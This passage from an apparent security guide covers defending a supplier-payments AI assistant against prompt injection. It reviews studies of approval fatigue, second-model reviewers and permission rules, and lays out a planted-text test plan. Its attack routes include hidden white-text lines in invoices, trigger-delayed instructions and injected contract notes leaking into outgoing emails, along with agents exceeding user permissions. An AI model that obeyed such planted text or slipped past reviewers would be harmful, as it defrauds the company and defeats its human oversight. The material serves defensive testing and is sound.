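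The volunteers made so few decisions that tiredness probably doesn't explain the 55%. The plainest screen didn't give them the facts they needed. But even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests in the test were unsafe. A clerk who almost never sees a fraudulent request has much less reason to be suspicious than the volunteers had.

The study also assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. In a separate test, the software that produces them detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in ten would never have reached a reviewer. When the researchers then had the software block actions without asking anyone, the share of unsafe effects for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Software that can state a forbidden consequence of a call can often block the call without a reviewer.

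### When the requests keep coming

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Several kinds of study provide evidence for it, but all have weaknesses.

In the collection by Zhong and colleagues, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports show how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because most come from public issue trackers, where people write when something has gone wrong, and nobody counted the prompts that prevented harm.

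Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They found that 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the real figures are probably worse. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) screened 16 people before an experiment, which is too few to establish a rate. Only 3 read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button to get rid of prompts.

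Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study of how people respond to approval requests, though the company has a product to promote. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act, but that alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. So the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

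The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a clerk handling her employer's money might be more careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic reviewer. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

### The supplier assistant's load

As first built, the assistant proposes 60 consequential actions a day. The clerk needs about 3 minutes to open an invoice and compare it with the order, so checking all 60 this way would take her 3 hours. Spending 20 seconds on each would take only 20 minutes, but in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the two plainest screens spent about 20 seconds per request and approved around half of the unsafe ones.

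Suppose that 1 action in 5,000 is fraudulent. At 60 actions a day, the clerk would see a fraud about every 83 working days, or three times a year. In between, she would approve thousands of genuine actions, each giving her a little more reason to expect the next to be genuine. If she caught only 5% of frauds, like the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, she would stop one in about seven years. This suggests how little routine approval might achieve, though the settings differ too much for it to be a forecast.

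Suppose 6 of the 60 actions are changes of bank details, which would mean raising the policy's limit from five changes a day to six. With the verified form, someone in accounts checks each change by calling a number already on file. At 10 minutes a call, that takes an hour a day, or 250 hours over 250 working days. At £16 an hour, the calls cost £4,000 a year, which is the amount allowed for the form in the earlier estimate.

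The calls take a third as long as carefully reviewing everything, and they are a better check. If every fraud is an attempt to change an account, one in 500 of the caller's cases is a fraud, instead of one in 5,000. She can also learn from the supplier whether it asked for the change, which she could not learn from any screen.

The other 54 actions still need a decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort them. Software first refuses whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and sends only the remainder to a person. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. For the supplier assistant, with illustrative numbers, this might give:

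| Actions each day | What happens to them | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 web requests | Software allows addresses from the supplier record and refuses others | None |
| 32 emails | Software allows 28 standard replies to addresses on file, and a person reads the other 4 for 3 minutes each | 12 minutes |
| 14 payments | The clerk spends 1 minute on each of the 10 that match their order and 5 minutes on each of the other 4 | 30 minutes |
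| 6 changes of bank details | Someone calls the supplier for 10 minutes | 60 minutes |

The total is 1 hour 42 minutes, a little over half the time needed to review every action for 3 minutes each. Reviewers spend nearly all of it on cases where they can find information the software doesn't have. If the company can't spare that time, it should let the assistant do less, because shortening each review would lead reviewers to go back to clicking through in 20 seconds.

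### Actions, plans, rules and a second model

So far the person has approved one action at a time. She could instead approve a plan in advance, write a standing rule, or leave the decision to a second model.

| Form of approval | Case for it | Main weakness | Use for the supplier assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The person sees the actual amount, recipient and account | Takes the most time, and attention falls with repetition | Bank changes and payments that don't match an order |
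| A plan | One decision covers a whole job | The values may not be known yet | Unusual jobs that staff request |
| A standing rule | Gives the same answer every time, without a wait | May cover cases its author never thought of | Standard replies and web requests |
| A second model | Doesn't tire, and can review every call | The same text may mislead it, and it may not know what the company authorised | An extra check that can stop a call but not release one |

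People seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to act. Many of those users may prefer another way of doing the work, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Approving a plan also doesn't protect against a false amount in a permitted field, so software still has to check the value when the agent makes the call.

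The user can also review the agent's work at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. The payment queue works similarly, since no money moves until the clerk releases it. But this method can't undo sending an email or revealing a password, so those actions need a check beforehand.

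#### Standing rules

Rules written in advance should spare people most approval prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second decided only on the actions a model passed to them. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

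People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those helped by a model. After adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule writers and those helped by a model was less certain.

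Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule, so the rules themselves were mostly not at fault. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. These results are poor evidence against firm rules, because hardly anyone wrote them.

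The result also complicates the usual account of fatigue. The rule writers saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. Yan can't say why, partly because the rule writers' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Reducing the number of prompts evidently isn't enough to make people careful. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company can't find out whether its approvals work by asking staff whether they feel in control. The simulation lasted only minutes and involved no real money or data.

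People may be more willing to grant lasting permission when its scope is narrow. ConLeash, designed by Li and colleagues, lets users choose the scope when a request comes up, for instance allowing searches of one folder rather than any use of the search tool. A later call outside that scope prompts the user again. The 16 participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary "Always Allow" button. The designers were testing their own system, and the experiment measured what people chose, so it doesn't show that the choices were safe.

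For the supplier company, this suggests rules such as "standard replies to Harbour Timber may go to the address on file". The head of accounts should write these rules at a quiet moment, because a clerk trying to clear her screen will tend to choose whichever rule stops the prompts.

Software could also learn the rules from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the choices of 205 people to predict whether a user would let an assistant share a piece of data. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and so wrong about once in every seven decisions. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, in which case the software would learn to repeat the clerk's careless approvals. Such predictions could suggest rules for the head of accounts to consider, but they shouldn't become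 rules automatically.

#### A second model as the reviewer

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that models can't replace people in approving an agent's actions, because a model that guards another can be misled by the same planted text, and neither has access to wishes the user never wrote down. They also cite industry practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions as they came up, and none relied on a model alone. This second argument weakened in August, when Anthropic made a model the default reviewer in its coding agent for individual and team plans, with people taking over only after repeated blocks or when the agent asks them.

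Only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous commands, while the model blocked 89% of them. Adding a person as a second layer would have helped little. The model let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with the three email checks considered earlier, the second layer mostly failed where the first one did.

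Those commands were clearly dangerous no matter who had asked for them, but a model does much worse when the danger depends on what the user has authorised. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 calls that they defined as exceeding the user's earlier permission, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 6 of those calls, though the researchers acknowledge that it was not designed to track such permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists unclear intentions and missing context as reasons the reviewer may allow a risky action. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

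A change of bank details is one of these harder cases, because a forged account number looks exactly like a genuine one. A second model has nothing to compare it with until somebody calls the supplier.

A second model can draw attention to odd payments, but its warning only helps if people act on it. In the experiment by Yan, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, and they approved 46% of them. The supplier company should let the second model hold payments but never release them. It should also give the model the queue entry, the order and the supplier record instead of the email, so that a forger's wording can't reach it directly. The clerk should have to record what she checked before releasing a held payment.

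## Testing the whole system and keeping it within its limits

The company could test the second model with payments that contain known errors, and test the mailbox filter with a collection of hostile emails. Both could pass while a hostile invoice still gets through. Suppose the filter examines the body of each email, and a separate program later turns attached invoices into text. That program has to extract every word, including a line in white type that no person would see. Each program does its job correctly, but the white line reaches the model without going through the filter. Only a test that sends an invoice through both programs would find the fault.

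*How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by the security company Snyk, points out that grading only a model's next tool call misses a malicious call that comes three steps later or gets the same result through a different tool. The agent's final answer is also poor evidence of what it did. In a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. A test therefore has to record the system's actions as well as its answers to the user.

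### Following planted text through the system

The supplier company can test the handoffs by planting harmless text and seeing how far it gets. It should use a copy of the system with the same settings but test suppliers and test bank accounts.

1. Write several texts for each source and put a different code in each, such as `TEST-MAIL-014`. Some should contain only the code, to show where text travels. Others should ask for a harmless action, such as emailing the code to an outside address that the company controls. A third group should contain a false fact and no instruction, such as an invoice for £64,000 against an order for £6,400.

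2. Deliver each text the way an outsider would. Send the email, attach the invoice, publish the web page, and have someone in purchasing paste a supplier's paragraph into a contract note. Writing straight to the search index would skip the software that labels new documents.

3. Run the same ordinary tasks with and without the planted text, so that any difference in the plan is visible.

4. For each run, record whether the text reached the model's input, changed the plan or a value, got into a call that the enforcement point allowed, passed approval, and left the company.

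5. Leave the text in place and run unrelated tasks over the next few days. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's guidance on AI security, describes instructions that wait for a trigger, such as a rule in a calendar invitation that opens the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. In the supplier assistant, a code may also return through the sent mail.

Here are invented results from 300 runs for each source:

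| Source | Reached the input | Changed the plan or a value | Allowed by the enforcement point | Approved, or needed no approval | Left the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 300 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoices | 300 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Web pages | 300 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract notes | 180 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The invoices changed the most values, but the enforcement point blocked 17 of the 19 payments because they didn't match their orders. The clerk rejected the other two, which had no orders to compare against.

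The contract notes are the main problem because the orchestrator copies text from them into the "reference" field of the standard reply to suppliers. The enforcement point checks the reply's address and template but not that field, and standard replies need no approval. The failure rate is 7 in 180, or 3.9%. This excludes another 120 runs in which the retriever never picked the planted note, since those runs didn't test anything after retrieval. The company should remove the field and run the test again.

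### Counting the work that still gets done

The company also needs to know how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, with and without an attack, and how many legitimate actions the controls block.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at three universities trained small models to resist injection with a system called PIPETTE and compared them with models protected by existing defences. Under one attack, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' real tasks. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with any facts the agent needs from it.

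Suppose the supplier assistant's team replays a day's 400 harmless emails, of which 360 suit the fixed workflow. With every control on, the assistant handles 348 of those 360 correctly. In 5 of the 12 failures, a control blocked a legitimate action. When the team replays the same emails without web access, the assistant handles 346 correctly. Web access adds two completed tasks a day, which is a small benefit for giving the assistant another source to read and another action to take.

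### What zero successes in 300 trials means

After removing the reference field, the company runs another 300 trials with planted notes, making sure that each note reaches the input. Nothing leaves the company. The true success rate could still be above zero, so the question is how high it could be. If each trial has the same chance *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

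(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 emails still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The same calculation applies to the accounts clerk. The company can agree with her that false payments will occasionally appear in her queue, without telling her when. If she stops all 20 test payments in a year, the upper limit on her miss rate is still about 14%, because 20 trials is a small sample.

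Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Help Net Security reports that the PIPETTE researchers compared two automatic attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. At worst, attacks broke 19 of its 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with new wording. Forty tasks is a small test, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

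Suppose the company's 300 planted notes are 30 rewordings each of ten attacks, and all rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together. The company then has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%. The team should count the different attacks in its test before it calculates the limit.

### Attackers who learn between attempts

The 63% figure also assumes that the hundredth attempt has the same chance as the first, but an attacker who learns from earlier failures can do better. Off-the-shelf attacks on the PIPETTE-trained models succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of attempts and the other a share of tasks, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had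 already broken them on an unprotected model. Still, a company that knew only the first figure would have had little reason to expect the second.

The formula can also overstate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. At a fixed 4.7% per attempt, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The most likely explanation is that some attacks fail however often they are repeated, while others succeed quickly.

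Anthropic's test of a later model, Claude Opus 5, as an agent that operates a screen shows this unevenness. The attacking tool made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded 0.54% of the time, or about 15 times in 2,800. All of those successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The average would greatly understate the risk for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

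Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in its November 2026 challenge, which may have included other kinds of attack besides injection. Only 1,179 of them broke a model, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of about 133 each. The overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt therefore overstates how often most participants succeeded and greatly understates how often the best did.

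The supplier company should therefore report how many scenarios an attacker broke within a stated number of attempts. It should also pay a skilled tester to attack the test copy for a week, with access to the logs so that they can adapt. The company has to close any path the tester finds, but if the tester finds none, that shows only that one person couldn't get through in a week.

### Injection results for current models

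The best published figures come from independent testers and from system cards, the reports developers issue with new models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, from July 2026, is unusually detailed, although the company has released newer models since. It includes results for Anthropic's and other developers' models, all run by Anthropic, on an injection benchmark built from Gray Swan's contests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer results that Gray Swan obtained itself.

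| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, injection benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.2% |
| Same | 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 1 | Whatever the public service includes | 3.1% |
| Same | 15 | Whatever the public service includes | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Off | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Same | 200 per scenario | On | 4 of 40 scenarios |
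| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 per scenario | Off | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Same | 10 per scenario | On | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not stated | 94.3% |

The Opus 5 figures are with extended reasoning turned on. In the coding test, Anthropic used an attacking tool optimised against earlier models, so some of Opus 5's improvement over them may come from the attacks being less suited to it. But the tool could practise on the test scenarios, which a forger emailing a company can't do. The web-browsing result of 0 in 129 is consistent with a rate of up to 2.3% for new scenarios of the same kind. The tracker's results may come from a later version of the benchmark, so Gemini's 2.3% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't establish which is safer.

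A newer test can also make an older score obsolete. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached top scores on the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to look for new attacks.

A model's failure rate depends heavily on the work it does and the software around it, so none of these figures is a failure rate for the supplier assistant. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When it operated a screen, 78.6% of the attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% with improved safeguards, without changing the model.

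A system's attack success rate can be lower than its model's benchmark rate, because the enforcement point can refuse the harmful call. It can also be higher, because benchmarks of planted instructions don't count false invoices that contain no instructions. Published rates are useful for choosing between models only if the tests allowed the same number of attempts and used the same safeguards.

### Deciding whether to deploy

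After testing, the company should record whether each path is closed and, if it isn't, how much an attacker could make the company lose and who has signed to accept that loss. The National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that an injection has already worked, so the table below shows the losses if neither the model resists the injection nor the clerk notices it.

The supplier company removes web access. Together with the verified form, this leaves six source-action pairs, with emails, invoices and contract notes each paired with outgoing emails and payments. The company also limits payments without a purchase order to £10,000 a day across all suppliers. The amounts are illustrative.

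| Path | Status | Largest loss | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any source to a change of bank details | Closed to the model, though a false confirmation could still change a record | £80,000 | Head of accounts |
| Any source to a web request, or a web page to any action | Closed | None by this route | Nobody needs to |
| Emails, invoices and notes to a payment | Open, with the order check, the daily limit and the clerk | £50,000 | Head of accounts |
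| Emails, invoices and notes to an outgoing email | Open, to addresses on file | One supplier's contract terms, valued at £15,000 | Head of purchasing |

The payment loss is £50,000 because accounts compares payments with suppliers' statements only once a week, so false payments of £10,000 a day could continue for five working days. A ten-minute comparison every day would reduce the loss to £10,000 and cost about £670 a year at £16 an hour. The head of accounts should ask for this before she signs. The company could also recover most of the money from the real suppliers who received it.

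The person who accepts a loss should control the budget that would cover it. IT can explain the risk and the test results, but if IT also accepted the loss, it would be approving its own work, because it built the assistant.

The company can introduce the supplier assistant's functions in stages. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the joint guidance from the six security agencies recommends having controls from the outset and deploying gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks. The assistant could spend its first month sorting emails and drafting replies that staff send themselves. If the drafts are good, it could then send standard replies itself, and later handle payments.

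The signatures cover only the system that the company tested. Each of these changes should start a new review:

- A new source. If the assistant also reads purchasing's delivery calendar, the open pairs increase from six to eight.
- A new tool, including a new version of an old one or a changed description.
- A new model, even if the vendor calls it an upgrade.
- A wider permission, such as a higher payment limit or a connection to another agent.

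After a change, the team needs to repeat only the tests it could affect, but a new model affects nearly all of them. The company should ask the vendor for notice of model changes and record the model version with every call. If the vendor won't provide version numbers, the team can run 30 planted emails through the test copy each day. This would reveal a drastic change but not a small one, because even if none of the 30 emails succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is still about 10%.

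### Records that connect an action to its cause

Once the assistant is running, the company has to be able to explain any payment the assistant makes, and the service account's entry in the bank log isn't enough for that. Surapani and colleagues ask that every consequential action be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

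They describe each tool call by seven items: the chain of people and programs whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and the evidence of where the content came from. For the supplier assistant, a record that links these to the approval might look like this:

```
case        2291
authority   head of accounts -> supplier assistant
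scope       queue payments, supplier 118, order 3310
started by  email 88412 from Harbour Timber, 09:14
read        invoice 5107 (outside), order 3310 (own record)
versions    model 4.2, instructions 17, payment policy 9
proposed    queue_payment(supplier 118, order 3310, 6400)
decision    allowed, amount matches order
approver    accounts clerk, 15:02, copy of screen saved
result      payment 7745 released, 15:03
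```

The case number has to appear in every program's own log as well, or an investigator will have to match the entries by time. Ordinary software should write the record, and the assistant should not have permission to change it. Once a month, somebody who didn't build the system should pick five payments and try to trace each one back to the email that started it.

Because the logs can hold confidential text, the supplier company can keep only document numbers and versions in the main log and store the full text separately, with access limited to fewer people and a fixed deletion date.

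A few events should trigger an immediate alarm because they should almost never happen, such as a call to a tool that IT has removed, a payment without a matching enforcement decision, or a sudden rise in refusals for one sender. The company can also add a note about an invented supplier, containing an unusual phrase, to the contract notes. No real task needs that note, so if the phrase appears in an outgoing email, something has gone wrong with the search or its permissions. An alarm can safely trigger an automatic hold on one sender's emails, but a person should decide whether to stop the whole assistant.

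### Stopping the assistant and repairing the damage

Closing the assistant's program doesn't stop payments that are already in the queue, and it doesn't disable a password that someone has stolen. When an alarm looks real, the order of work matters:

1. Freeze the payment queue and hold outgoing email.
2. Disable the service account in the mailbox, the document store and the payment system.
3. Save the logs and a copy of the suspicious text before anyone deletes anything.
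4. Cancel all active tokens, replace passwords and keys, and confirm that the old ones no longer work.
5. Find everything the suspicious text reached, remove it, and undo what can be undone.

The company should practise the first two steps and time them. Without web requests and bank changes, the assistant takes 46 consequential actions in an eight-hour day, so at its normal pace it would take about two during a 20-minute shutdown. A thief using the assistant's password directly could work much faster, and only the limits in the enforcement point would then restrict the loss.

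Removing poisoned text takes time because it gets copied to other places. Suppose purchasing discovers that a contract note gives Harbour Timber's payment term as 7 days, although the signed contract says 30. The log shows that the assistant read the passage in 11 cases. Four of these led to early payments, and three led to emails that repeated the false term. The team has to correct the note and delete the old passage, which may still be in the search index. It also has to exclude the three emails from searches, because they are in the shared mailbox, where the assistant can read them again. Any summaries made from the passage or the emails need checking too, and the team has to make sure that the next restore from backup doesn't bring the false note back. Afterwards, someone should ask the assistant when Harbour Timber's next invoice is due and check which documents it uses.

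If the assistant had a memory, the search would have to cover that too. An instruction that takes effect only after a trigger may have arrived months before it does any harm, so the team should search the whole history for the text, not just the period since the first bad action.

How the company undoes an action depends on the kind of action. The accounts department can restore a changed record from its previous version, but it must also find every payment that used the wrong version. It can ask a supplier to return an overpayment or deduct it from the next invoice. After a mistaken email, the company can only tell the recipient about the mistake and change whatever the email revealed, such as a password. Suppliers also need someone to contact, because they may notice an error before the company does.

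### Checking the list against official guidance

CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May with a short list of its recommendations. The supplier company's plan covers all of them, but the list is too general to show whether the plan is good enough.

| Recommendation in CISA's notice | What the supplier company does | Not specified in the notice |
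|---|---|---|
| Fit agent risks into the existing security framework | Named managers accept each remaining loss | How large a loss is acceptable |
| Avoid broad or unrestricted access | Removes web access and the permission to change bank details | Which permissions count as broad |
| Use layered defences, strong identity management and oversight | Combines the order check, separate credentials and the clerk | How to find out whether the layers fail together |
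| Model threats, monitor continuously and assess security regularly | Keeps the drawings, logs and planted-text tests up to date | What to log, how many trials to run and how often |

NCSC-NZ's page *Joint Guidance* describes the document, which the New Zealand agency co-wrote, as covering risks from components, integrations and downstream use. That scope supports testing the whole system, although the page doesn't describe a test.

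The supplier assistant doesn't comply with one point in the guidance, which restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Sorting emails and sending standard replies may qualify, although the emails contain confidential prices. Queueing payments is hard to call low-risk, even with a daily limit and a clerk who releases them. The head of accounts should record this as a deliberate departure from the guidance, with her reasons. If she isn't willing to, the assistant can still match invoices with orders, and the clerk can queue the payments herself.
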